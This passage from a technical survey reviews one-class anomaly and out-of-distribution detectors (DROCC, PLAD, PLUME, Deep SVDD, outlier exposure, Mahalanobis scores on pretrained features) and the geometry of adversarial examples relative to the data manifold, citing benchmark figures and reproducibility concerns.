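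That last result is odd because the random negatives are just grainy photographs of airplanes. At radius 8, the grain is faint and typically shifts each colour value by about 9 of the 255 brightness steps. At radius 28, the shift is about 32 steps. Neither kind of negative looks like a ship or a dog, so the scores depend on how well a boundary between clean and grainy airplanes also separates airplanes from other subjects.

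The search may also move points less than the algorithm suggests. In the code that Goyal and Jain (2020) released, the command for airplanes uses steps of length 0.001, and the default is 50 steps, so the search can move a point by at most 0.05 on a sphere of radius 8. This leaves the point close to where it started, which fits the small difference between searched and random negatives on airplanes. It does not fit the 17-point difference on deer, for which the paper lists the same step length and a radius of 32. The paper's runs may have used more steps.

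On ten classes of larger photographs from ImageNet, DROCC averaged 72.8 and Deep SVDD 63.3. The biggest gain was on French horns, from 53.1 to 77.0, and Deep SVDD was slightly ahead only on golf balls. DROCC also had the best F1 scores on three tabular datasets. On one of them, a set of heart measurements called Arrhythmia, it scored 69 and Deep SVDD scored 54.

Others have had trouble matching these figures. Cai and Fan (2022), in *Perturbation Learning Based Anomaly Detection*, ran the released code and got an average of 69.9 on CIFAR-10, with 62.3 instead of 80.0 on ships. On Arrhythmia they got an F1 score of 32.3, less than half the original score and well below Deep SVDD's.

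### Noisy dimensions and DROCC-LF

DROCC measures the shell with Euclidean distance, which counts every input dimension equally. To show the weakness of this, Goyal and colleagues added eight dimensions of Gaussian noise to the sine wave. If each noise value has a standard deviation of 1, the noise alone typically puts two normal points at the same place on the wave about 4 units apart. The radius has to grow to a similar size, and Goyal and colleagues set it to √10 ≈ 3.2. A shift of 0.2 or even 1 in the wave is small by comparison, and DROCC's boundary became about as loose as those of Deep SVDD and the one-class SVM.

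Their variant DROCC-LF repairs this with a learned distance,

$$\mathrm{dist}(x,\tilde x)=\sqrt{\sum_{k}w_k\big(x^{(k)}-\tilde x^{(k)}\big)^2},\qquad w_k=\left|\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial x^{(k)}}(x)\right|,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th input value. The weight $w_k$ measures how strongly that value affects the network's output, and the algorithm recalculates it every epoch. Suppose the two wave dimensions have weight 1 and the noise dimensions 0.01. A noise vector of length 3 then counts as only 0.3, while a vertical shift of 0.5 still counts as 0.5. A small radius can now separate the wave from points beside it, and the boundary that DROCC-LF learned was nearly optimal. The projection has no simple formula any more, so the algorithm finds it with a one-dimensional grid search.

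DROCC-LF needs some labelled anomalies ("LF" appears to refer to the low false positive rate it aims for). These anomalies help the network learn which dimensions to ignore, but it may give a low weight to a dimension that matters only for anomalies missing from the labelled set. The generated negatives can then lie much further out along that dimension, so the detector may accept moderate anomalies there.

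In one test, handwritten zeros were normal and ones were the labelled anomalies. The test set also contained zeros with half the pixels masked. When 3% of anomalies were accepted, an ordinary classifier accepted 54% of the real zeros, Deep SAD 90.9% and DROCC-LF 99.4%. A simpler version, which adds a classification loss for the labelled anomalies but keeps Euclidean distance, accepted 98.2%, so most of the gain over Deep SAD did not depend on the learned distance. The learned distance mattered more in recognising the spoken word "Marvin" among near misses such as "Marvelous", where DROCC-LF accepted about 10% more of the real keywords than the other methods.

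### Tuning for each class

The radii in the CIFAR-10 table differ by a factor of five. Goyal and colleagues also chose the optimiser, the learning rate, the step length of the search and μ separately for each class. They call the choice of radius critical. A large radius leaves the boundary loose, while a very small one makes training difficult because the network can hardly separate the original points from the generated negatives.

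Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, object to tuning settings separately for each class. They used the same settings for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, although tuning by class would have improved their detector's scores significantly.

The objection is serious because choosing a radius by AUROC requires anomalies. Goyal and colleagues say they used cross-validation, and disabled lines in the released code build a validation set from 1,000 normal images and 9,000 images of the other classes. The active code instead uses the test set as the validation set and reports its AUROC after every epoch. Particle physicists who applied DROCC to collision data also relied on known anomalies. *Universal Anomaly Detection at the LHC* (2024) describes adding known signals to the validation data to stabilise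 training and guide the settings, although such a search is meant to find signals nobody has described.

Goyal and colleagues offer a rule for choosing the radius $r$ without anomalies. For inputs with $d$ values, each scaled to unit variance, the rule is to start near $r=\sqrt d/2$. For CIFAR-10 this gives 27.7, which is close to the radii for cats, ships and dogs but more than three times the radius for airplanes. For their ImageNet pictures, which have 150,528 values, it gives 194, but the radii they used range from 12 to 40.

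### Whether "robust" covers adversarial inputs

"Robust" in DROCC's name means robust to collapse. Goyal and colleagues don't report testing the trained detector against adversarial attacks, but the radii used in training indicate how much protection it could be expected to give.

The released code scales CIFAR-10 images by dividing each colour value by its standard deviation, which is about 0.25. Changing every value by 8/255 moves an image an L2 distance of 1.74 before scaling and about 7 after. The suggested radius of 27.7 is four times the scaled distance. The radii actually used start at 8, and for images γ is 1, so the shell has no thickness and every negative lies exactly $r$ from its original. All the CIFAR-10 negatives are therefore farther from the original than an 8/255 attack can move it, though only slightly farther for airplanes and automobiles. A radius of 8 corresponds to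 changing every value by about 9/255, and a radius of 40 to about 46/255.

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the same output for every change to an input within the perturbation budget. DROCC's loss trains the network to accept the original input and reject points at distance $r$, but does not constrain its output in between. Even if training succeeds perfectly, an attacker who wants a real airplane rejected needs only a change of size $r$, which is slightly larger than the usual budget.

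An attacker who wants an anomaly accepted starts from the anomaly itself. Two randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images are about $\sqrt{2\times3072}\approx78$ units apart after scaling. The nearest normal image may be much closer than that, but many anomalies probably start well outside the spheres that contain the negatives, where the loss does not constrain the network.

For ImageNet, by contrast, a full 8/255 change to one of these larger images has a length of about 49 if the scaling is similar. This exceeds every radius in the paper, so the negatives lie within the attack budget. Training therefore teaches the network to reject altered versions of normal photographs that an attacker could produce, which makes false alarms easier to trigger. These calculations concern only what the loss rewards, and the trained network's actual robustness may be higher or lower.

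### Learning how to perturb

Later methods try to avoid a fixed radius. Cai and Fan's detector, PLAD, trains a second network to choose the perturbation. For each example $x_i$ this network outputs two vectors, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, and the negative is $\tilde x_i=\alpha_i\odot x_i+\beta_i$, where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Both networks minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell(f(x_i),1)+\ell(f(\tilde x_i),-1)+\lambda\big(\|\alpha_i-\mathbf 1\|^2+\|\beta_i\|^2\big)\Big].$$

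The last term is zero when the negative equals the original, so it keeps perturbations small. DROCC searches for negatives that raise the classifier's loss, whereas the second network helps lower the loss by making negatives that are easy to recognise given how small their perturbations are. Training therefore doesn't alternate between raising and lowering the loss. But the two networks could learn to add and detect a small, distinctive mark that has little to do with real anomalies, and the loss would not penalise this.

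PLAD averaged 75.1 on CIFAR-10, 5.2 points above Cai and Fan's run of DROCC but only 0.9 above the original DROCC figure. When the normal data were images from all ten classes and the anomalies were blends of two photographs, PLAD scored 72.7, Deep SVDD 63.6 and DROCC 60.9. Tuning is a problem for PLAD because λ, the optimiser and the learning rate could vary by class.

Hermary, Gaudillière and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation*, perturb the features of a frozen, pretrained network instead of pixels. Their detector, PLUME, generates negatives as

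$$\tilde x_i=(I+\alpha_i\beta_i^\top)x_i=x_i+(\beta_i^\top x_i)\,\alpha_i,$$

so the size of the change depends on the example's own features. PLUME also uses a *contrastive loss*, which pulls normal examples together in the classifier's internal features and pushes negatives away. It averaged 84.5 on CIFAR-10. With λ the same for every class, Hermary and colleagues measured what each part contributes.

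| Perturbation of the features | Without contrastive loss | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 77.5 | 73.7 |
| PLAD's form | 68.4 | 61.4 |
| PLUME's form | 76.8 | 83.4 |

Learned perturbations were no better than plain noise until Hermary and colleagues added the contrastive loss. They also kept the epoch with the best AUROC, which can't be computed without anomalies. Gui and colleagues had already scored 96.6 on CIFAR-10 with a simple store of pretrained features, though their setup was different. Generating negatives is therefore not obviously the best use of such features.

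Hermary and colleagues leave methods that rely on rotated images out of their main comparison, even though these score highest on CIFAR-10. Such methods benefit because photographs of cars and animals are nearly always upright. Goyal and colleagues had tested for the same dependence on upright images in GEOM, which trains a network to recognise geometric transformations. When they added flips and small rotations to the data, GEOM's average fell from 86.0 to 69.1, while DROCC's fell from 74.2 to about 72. On images of spacecraft, which have no usual orientation, PLUME scored 77 at distinguishing debris from satellites, compared with 69 for PLAD.

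Later work mainly changes how the search finds the boundary. *ABounD* (2025) uses projected gradient descent to move normal features towards the region where the classifier is least certain, and adds a term that spreads them along the boundary. For time series, *BoundAD* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose the direction and size of each step, so the distance from normal data need not be fixed in advance. *Towards One-for-All Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data* (2026) instead combines several ways of generating negatives, on the grounds that any single rule covers few kinds of anomaly and can bias the boundary.

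## How detectors perform on natural out-of-distribution inputs

In 2018, Ruff and colleagues compared their new method, Deep SVDD, with five others in one-versus-rest tests. Deep SVDD averaged an AUROC of 94.8 on handwritten digits but only 64.8 on the photographs of CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 94.8 | 64.8 |
| One-class SVM | 91.3 | 64.8 |
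| Kernel density estimate | 86.9 | 64.9 |
| Isolation forest | 92.3 | 55.5 |
| Autoencoder | 89.7 | 59.4 |
| AnoGAN | 91.3 | 61.8 |

An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats an input as anomalous if a few splits separate it from the rest. AnoGAN trains an image generator on normal data and scores an input by how badly the generator reproduces it.

On photographs, training a network for the task did no better than a kernel density estimate, which only measures how close an input is to the training images. Ruff and colleagues set the width of the density estimate using normal images alone, so the small supervised advantage that the one-class SVM had in these tests doesn't explain the tie.

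The better method varies by class, which the averages don't show. The SVM beat Deep SVDD on deer (66.0 against 60.9), frogs (74.7 against 67.7) and trucks (75.9 against 73.1), while Deep SVDD was 2 to 5 points ahead on cars, cats, dogs and horses. Ruff and colleagues looked at the images that the density estimate ranked as most normal in the classes where it did best. Most of the truck pictures were divided horizontally into street and sky, and the deer and frog pictures had similar colours throughout. A method that compares whole images pixel by pixel picks up this global structure, whereas Deep SVDD's convolutional network builds its features from small patches. But the structure comes more from how people photograph deer than from the deer themselves, so a detector that relies on it would probably reject a picture of a deer in the snow.

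Digits are easier because they are centred on a plain black background, so the images differ mostly in the digit's shape. In photographs, the background, lighting and pose can vary as much within a class as between classes. The Deep SVDD loss does not train the network to keep the features that distinguish cats from dogs. Later tests fit this explanation. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) reports 97.6 for Deep SVDD on MNIST and 86.3 on Fashion-MNIST, but 61.1 on larger photographs from ImageNet, 59.0 on bird species and 56.8 on textures. In the original DROCC paper, the method's generated negatives raised the CIFAR-10 average to 74.2.

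### Tables of measurements

Deep SVDD did worse still on tabular data. Béthune and colleagues compared 15 methods on 19 datasets, such as thyroid tests and network connections. They took the existing methods' scores from a benchmark called ADBench. Deep SVDD's average rank was 11.2, compared with 7.5 for the one-class SVM and 4.5 for the isolation forest. Its average AUROC was 52.9, which is close to chance, while the SVM averaged 76.6 and the isolation forest 84.8.

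Unlike the image tests, this comparison included the anomalies in the training data, without labels. They made up between 0.03% and 36% of each dataset. One-class Deep SVDD pulls every training example towards the centre with equal weight, so it learns to map these anomalies there too.

Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because the other methods trained on the same kind of data. In one set of satellite measurements, only 71 of 5,803 examples were anomalies, yet Deep SVDD scored 53.1 and the SVM 97.3. Deep SVDD may be poorly suited to tabular data. Most of these datasets have fewer than 40 variables, so they contain less irrelevant detail to discard than a photograph does, and a network that shrinks its outputs may discard something useful. The implementation also matters, as the two very different published scores for Deep SVDD on KDDCUP showed. The rank of 11.2 is therefore a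 poor guide to how a carefully tuned version would perform on clean data.

### Normal data with several modes

Normal data often have several *modes*, or regions where the data are dense. *A Mathematical Optimization Approach to Multisphere Support Vector Data Description* (2025) gives the example of credit card use, where one customer may have several distinct spending patterns.

Suppose the normal data form two clusters on a line, from −6 to −4 and from 4 to 6. The smallest sphere that holds both has its centre at 0 and a radius of 6. If the score is the squared distance from the centre, an anomaly at 0 scores 0, while every normal input scores at least 16. The detector therefore ranks anomalies in the gap as more normal than any normal input, and its AUROC on them is 0. The proportion of empty space in the sphere grows quickly with dimension. For two balls of radius 1 whose centres are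 10 apart, the enclosing sphere has 18 times their combined area in the plane and about 30 million times their combined volume in ten dimensions.

As with the octagonal and triangular stop signs, Deep SVDD could map both clusters to the centre and the gap between them elsewhere, but mapping the gap elsewhere doesn't lower its loss.

One remedy is to use several centres. *Multi-Class Deep SVDD* (2023), a method for classifying astronomical objects, trains one network with a separate centre $c_j$ for each known class of normal data. The anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest centre,

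$$s(x)=\min_j\|\varphi(x;W^*)-c_j\|^2.$$

In the example on the line, centres at −5 and 5 give the anomaly at 0 a score of 25, while no normal input scores above 1. The nearest centre also indicates which class an input belongs to. Ordinary Deep SVDD cannot do this because, as *Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) points out, it does not use class labels.

*Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that even with extra centres, inputs from one normal class may still fall inside another class's sphere. Its method trains all the centres and radii together with the shared network and rejects any input outside every sphere. Unlike the 2025 multisphere method, it requires class labels, which a bank is unlikely to have for its customers' spending patterns.

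Another remedy is to train a separate detector for each class and accept an input if any of them does. This makes it easy to add a class later, but the errors accumulate. If each of ten detectors wrongly accepts 5% of anomalies, independently of the others, together they accept $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Errors accumulate in the same way when one network has several spheres, but a shared network can learn from the other classes what each sphere should exclude, whereas a separate detector for airplanes is never trained on ships.

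### One-class detectors on an early layer

A classifier's last layers make the problem of several modes worse, because training pushes the classes apart. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) plots the features just before the output of a network trained on CIFAR-10. The ten classes formed ten separate clusters, and images from other datasets were hard to distinguish from them. In an earlier layer, the ten classes formed a single cluster, and most of the images from other datasets lay around it.

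They therefore left the classifier unchanged and trained a one-class SVM on the output of an early layer. To keep the SVM's input short, they reduced each channel (a grid of feature values) to its mean absolute value. The table gives the AUROC for a ResNet classifier with CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

| Outside images | Highest class probability | ODIN | Class-wise Mahalanobis | Early-layer SVM |
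|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 87.7 | 95.2 | 73.8 | 98.3 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 90.3 | 98.0 | 73.5 | 99.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.0 | 97.6 | 96.6 | 98.7 |

The first method flags an input when the classifier's highest class probability is low. ODIN improves on it by rescaling the probabilities and slightly altering the input. The Mahalanobis method measures how far the input is from each class's mean in a late layer.

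The SVM trains without anomalies, but choosing the network layer that supplies its features requires some. Abdelzad and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one with the lowest error on TinyImageNet, which also appears in the table. This overlap probably did little to improve the reported results, since selection with three other outside datasets gave the same layer, the thirteenth of the ResNet's residual layers.

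A more serious limitation is that all the out-of-distribution images came from other datasets, and many had been shrunk to CIFAR-10's size. Early layers respond to edges, colours and fine texture, so the SVM may have detected traces of the resizing. Abdelzad and colleagues did not test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the standard near-OOD test.

### A driving simulator

A camera on a moving car captures many frames of the same scene, so a detector does not have to decide from a single image. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, used these repeated frames to monitor an emergency braking system in the driving simulator CARLA. The system's controller brakes based on a neural network's estimate of the distance to a stopped car ahead. The network had been trained only on light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of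 0 to 100. In one run with heavier rain, its estimate was off by almost 11 metres, and the car crashed.

Cai and Koutsoukos trained Deep SVDD on the same 8,160 images as the distance network and set aside another 2,040 for calibration. For each new frame, they calculate a *p-value*, the share of calibration images with an anomaly score at least as high as the frame's. They then combine the p-values of the last $N$ frames into

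$$M=\int_0^1\prod_{i=1}^{N} a\,p_i^{\,a-1}\,da,$$

and raise an alarm when $M$ exceeds a threshold. With $N=10$, ten p-values of 0.5 give an $M$ of about 0.2, while ten p-values of 0.01 give about 180 million. A single odd frame, such as one with an unfamiliar road sign, has far less effect than a run of them.

Of 200 simulated drives, 92 included rain heavier than in training. The detector detected the heavier rain in all 92 and raised zero to two false alarms in the other 108, depending on the window and threshold. The average detection delay was 12 to 21 frames, or 0.6 to 1 second. A car at the starting speed of about 95 km/h travels 16 to 28 metres in that time. Each frame took about 2.2 milliseconds to check. A variational autoencoder, which has to generate several reconstructions of each frame, was about as accurate but took 19 to 75 milliseconds.

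Heavy rain is a favourable case because it affects the whole image and persists for many frames. A window would help much less with an unfamiliar object that is visible only briefly. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 frames, which required drives with heavy rain as well as normal ones.

### Distances in pretrained features

The largest gains on photographs came from networks pretrained to distinguish many kinds of object. DN2, which compares an image's pretrained features with those of its nearest normal neighbours, scored 92.5 on one-versus-rest CIFAR-10, nearly 28 points above Deep SVDD.

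Liznerski and colleagues needed no normal images because they used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to give matching images and captions similar features. When ships were the normal class, for example, they checked whether each image's features were closer to those of "a photo of a ship" or "a photo of something". The method scored an average of 98.5 on CIFAR-10 and 99.9 on 30 ImageNet classes, but only 59.0 on MNIST. It also needs a name for the normal class, which is easy to provide for stop signs but harder for the healthy vibrations of a gearbox.

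Tests with pretrained features arguably don't show how well a detector handles unfamiliar anomalies, because CLIP was probably trained on many images of ships and dogs. Liznerski and colleagues raise this concern. They note that when CLIP's developers removed images that overlapped with the test data, average performance dropped only insignificantly. That check addresses duplicate images, but CLIP has probably still learned the anomalous classes from other images.

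For normal data with several classes, the simplest strong method is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures distance from the mean relative to how much the data vary in each direction. If $z$ is an input's feature vector and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the normal features, the score is

$$s(z)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

A shift of 1 from the centre adds 0.01 to the squared Mahalanobis distance in a direction where normal data have a standard deviation of 10, and 100 where the standard deviation is 0.1. This score is the squared distance from a centre after a linear map, so it has the same form as Deep SVDD's score, but the map comes from a formula instead of training. The map stretches the directions in which normal data vary little and discards none, so it cannot collapse all inputs to a single point.

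In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) applied this score to the unmodified features of DINOv3, a vision network. They fitted one mean and one covariance to all the normal classes together, without labels. The table gives the AUROC for the smallest and largest of three network sizes.

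| Normal data | Anomalies | Kind | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | far | 99.7 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces (CelebA) | far | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | near | 86.4 | 97.0 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | SSB-hard | near | 71.4 | 86.5 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | NINCO | near | 70.0 | 90.8 |

The far-OOD results leave almost no room for improvement. Some older methods failed badly on the same tests. For example, the likelihood from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, scored 9.1 on house numbers, far below chance. Barkley and colleagues resized all the images in the smaller datasets in the same way, so that detectors could not use traces of resizing to tell the datasets apart. Near-OOD detection still needs improvement. With the large network, an SSB-hard image wrongly scores lower than a normal one in about one pair in seven.

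These results also qualify the case for using several centres, since a detector with a single centre for all ten CIFAR-10 classes still reached 97.0. One likely reason is that ten class means differ from one another in at most nine directions, while the large network's features have about a thousand dimensions. The Mahalanobis distance gives those nine directions less weight and keeps the rest. It would still miss an anomaly that differs from normal data only by lying between two classes.

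The choice of detector matters less as the network improves. Barkley and colleagues also tested ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the features and examines the local shape of their distribution. On the ImageNet tests, it scored 9.3 points below the Mahalanobis distance with the small network and 0.5 points below with the large one. They saw a similar pattern in text, where the Mahalanobis score for detecting requests outside an assistant's known topics rose from 79.1 with the older language model BERT to 90.3 with Qwen3-4B.

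A manufacturing defect may occupy only a small part of an image, so detectors for defects usually compare patches. The detector in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* stores the features of every patch from a few normal images. It then scores each new patch $p$ by its distance to the nearest stored patch $m$,

$$d(p)=\min_m\left(1-\langle\tilde p,\tilde m\rangle\right),$$

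where the tilde means that the vector is scaled to length 1. Other detectors train a decoder to reconstruct a pretrained network's features and flag the places where it fails. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports that this scores above 98 with nearly all the pretrained networks it tried, and up to 99.8 with the best. How well a network's features classified ImageNet pictures predicted most of the variation in defect detection (R² = 0.91).

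Park, Seo and Kim (2025), in *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks*, combine two student networks to detect both defects and unfamiliar objects. One learns to reconstruct the patch features of a pretrained teacher, and the other learns to reproduce the teacher's summary of the whole image. Using one model for several normal classes, the combined detector scored 97.8 on CIFAR-10 and 99.7 on MVTec-AD, a benchmark of manufacturing defects.

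### Outlier exposure

Even without a pretrained network, developers can usually collect pictures that don't show the normal class. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) proposed training detectors on a large auxiliary set of such outliers, and found that this also improved detection of kinds of anomalies not seen in training. For the stop-sign camera, the outliers could be random pictures from the internet.

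Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, adapted Deep SVDD to this setting. Their *hypersphere classifier* treats $\exp(-\|\varphi(x)\|^2)$ as the probability that an input is normal, so the centre is the origin. With $y_i=1$ for normal examples and 0 for outliers, the usual cross-entropy loss becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[y_i\|\varphi(x_i)\|^2-(1-y_i)\ln\!\big(1-e^{-\|\varphi(x_i)\|^2}\big)\Big].$$

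Without outliers, this loss is the Deep SVDD loss with its centre at the origin. An outlier at a squared distance of 4 from the centre adds 0.02 to the sum, while one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Deep SAD's inverse distance would add 100 for the closer outlier, so the new loss is much less sensitive to a few outliers near the centre.

When Liznerski and colleagues trained a one-class detector and an ordinary two-class classifier with the same outliers, the classifier did slightly better on most datasets. This is unexpected because the classifier draws a flat boundary through its feature space, so the region it accepts extends without limit, which should make it worse at catching unfamiliar anomalies.

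| One-versus-rest test | Deep SVDD, no outliers | Hypersphere classifier | Ordinary classifier | CLIP, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 98.5 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 61.1 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
| Bird species | 59.0 | 83.2 | 84.1 | 97.1 |
| Textures | 56.8 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 90.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| MNIST | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 59.0 |

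CLIP did even better after fine-tuning with outliers, with 99.6 on CIFAR-10 and 96.0 on MNIST.

Detectors can perform well with only a few outliers to train on. Ruff and colleagues found that 64 random images, used as training outliers, were enough for an ordinary classifier to beat the best earlier result on ImageNet, an AUROC of 85.7. By 2022 a stronger method had raised the best result to 91.6, and Liznerski and colleagues needed about 256 images to beat it. They also searched for the best single outlier, which gave the hypersphere classifier an AUROC of 77.7 on CIFAR-10. This is an upper limit, because the search used the test scores. The worst outlier it found gave 43.3.

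Ruff and colleagues suggest that each photograph is so informative because it contains structure at many scales, from fine texture to overall layout. They tested this by blurring the outliers, which removes fine detail first. Even slight blurring sharply reduced performance on ImageNet.

The outliers were also very similar in style to the anomalies. For CIFAR-10, they came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from, with the CIFAR images removed. Pictures of unrelated objects helped little on MVTec-AD, where the anomalies are scratches and missing parts. The hypersphere classifier scored about 70 there and the ordinary classifier 66, while a detector using pretrained features scored around 99. Both classifiers also needed more outliers when all classes but one were normal.

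### Whether SVDD-style training still helps

For ordinary photographs, SVDD-style training now adds little. PANDA, which fine-tunes a pretrained network with the Deep SVDD loss, scored 96.2 on CIFAR-10. That is 3.7 points above DN2 but 2.3 below CLIP with no further training. Gui and colleagues' trained module gained only 0.4 points over stored features. Fine-tuning also reintroduces the risk of collapse, which PANDA needs an extra safeguard to prevent.

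The whole-image student in Park and colleagues' detector minimises the squared distance between its output and the teacher's. This is the Deep SVDD loss with a different target for each image instead of one fixed centre. A network that gives every image the same output cannot match all those targets, so the collapsed solution is no longer optimal.

A compact region around a centre also helps when outliers are scarce or uninformative. The hypersphere classifier outperformed the ordinary classifier with fewer than about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10, and with fewer than about 32 on ImageNet and the bird species.

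The best case for SVDD-style training is data for which no suitable pretrained network exists. In *One-Class Intrusion Detection with Dynamic Graphs*, Liuliakov, Schulz and colleagues (2025) apply it to computer network traffic. Their model keeps a record of each computer's past connections. For every new connection, it joins the feature vectors of the two computers and measures the joined vector's distance from a centre. They trained the model on a day of harmless traffic and tested it on four days that included attacks. On all four days, it had a higher AUROC than an isolation forest, a nearest-neighbour method, and the same kind of graph network trained to predict the next connection.

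Most of the attacks came from a computer that was not in the training data, so the model might have just learned to flag an unfamiliar address. Liuliakov and colleagues checked this by adding 500 harmless connections from that computer to the training data, and performance remained high. The model caught most kinds of attack, but not the botnet traffic or the infiltration of the network from inside.

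## Whether adversarial inputs leave the data manifold

A one-class detector trained on photographs of stop signs can reject a yield sign because it looks different from a stop sign. A stop sign that an attacker has altered to fool a road-sign classifier still looks like a stop sign, so the detector must rely on some other difference to reject it. The usual proposal is that the alteration moves the photograph off the manifold of real photographs. If so, a detector that described the manifold well enough could flag adversarial inputs without being trained on any.

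### The argument for detection

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built a detector on the assumption that adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold. An attack changes the classifier's answer without changing the true label, whereas moving far enough along the manifold does change the true label, for example by turning one digit into another. They infer that a change with no meaning to a person must lead off the manifold. But small movements along the manifold often preserve the true label too. For example, a stop sign seen from a slightly different angle is still a stop sign, but a classifier may misclassify it.

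Feinman and colleagues distinguish three places where an altered image can end up: far from real images of the class that the classifier now assigns to it; close to those images but well away from the classifier's decision boundary, in a misclassified "pocket"; or close to both those images and the boundary. A density estimate for the assigned class easily catches an image far from that class but can miss one nearby. They therefore also measure uncertainty by running the classifier 50 times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and checking how much its outputs vary.

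They also tracked density estimates, computed from the features in the classifier's last hidden layer, during attacks on a few handwritten digits. As an attack progressed, the density for the true class fell and the density for the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed at about the step where the classifier's prediction changed.

Feinman and colleagues check whether an image classified as a speed limit sign resembles real speed limit signs. A stop-sign detector can only check whether the image resembles stop signs, and an altered stop sign does. The original image lies on the stop-sign manifold, so the altered image is at most the perturbation budget, ε, away from that manifold.

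### Many directions lead off the manifold

A manifold's *codimension* is the number of independent directions perpendicular to it. The 26-dimensional surface of CIFAR-10 images in the earlier example has codimension 3,046. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) that high codimension is a key source of adversarial inputs. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for correct answers on the manifold. To resist attacks of size ε, the classifier must also be correct at every point within ε of the manifold, and that region has all 3,072 dimensions.

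A 2020 theorem by Anders and colleagues, restated in *How to track your tangent space* (2026), shows that a function can be zero everywhere on the manifold and still have almost any chosen gradient perpendicular to it. This applies to anomaly scores as well as classifiers, so a detector could give every normal input a score of zero and still respond wrongly, or not at all, to changes that move an input off the manifold. The theorem shows only that this is possible, but in the trained networks that *How to track your tangent space* examines, the perpendicular gradients were far from arbitrary.

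To test which direction adversarial changes take, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained classifiers to separate two concentric circles, of radius 1 and 3, and added dimensions in which all the data were zero. They measured the angle between each adversarial change and the directions perpendicular to the circle. The last column below gives the share of random directions that would pass the same test, calculated from the geometry alone.

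| Codimension | Adversarial changes within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The attacks clearly tend to leave the circle in low codimension. In high codimension, the relevant case for images, almost every direction leads off the circle, so the angles show no such tendency.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, ran a similar test on images. They generated pictures of the letters A to J by shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating characters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew the manifold exactly. They attacked a classifier with projected gradient descent (PGD), then searched for the closest picture on the manifold to each adversarial one, keeping the font and letter fixed. The search almost always returned the original picture.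 The distance to the manifold was about the same as the length of the whole change, so the change was almost perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same result on real handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

Random noise would also have passed this test. The search could adjust only six numbers, which set the letter's position, shear, scale and rotation, but each image has 784 pixels. Only about 9% of a random change's length would lie along six directions. The allowed change to each pixel was also large, at 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 76 of the 255 brightness steps. Handwritten characters have a constant background, so changing any background pixel takes the image off the manifold.

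Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial images on the manifold, by changing the font's transformation or the internal code of an image generator instead of the pixels. Such images exist but were significantly harder to find, and they look like ordinary variations, such as an 8 without its tail. More training data lowered the success rate of these attacks along with the classifier's ordinary test error, but hardly affected the success of regular attacks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial inputs are generalisation errors, meaning normal inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Because these inputs are normal, a one-class detector should accept them.

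### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, offer an account of how training produces these weaknesses. They picture the images as a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, with cats and guacamoles scattered across it. In their model, the decision boundary first settles almost flat against the sheet, in a "clinging" phase, rather than forming vertical walls between the classes. It then develops shallow dimples that pass below each cat and above each guacamole. An attacker can therefore make the classifier label a cat as guacamole by moving the image a tiny distance down off the sheet and across the boundary, without moving it along the sheet to where the guacamoles are.

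The boundary behaved this way in small networks trained on data from a line in two dimensions and from a plane in three. For CIFAR-10, only the average distance from test images to the boundary could be measured. It dropped during the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further.

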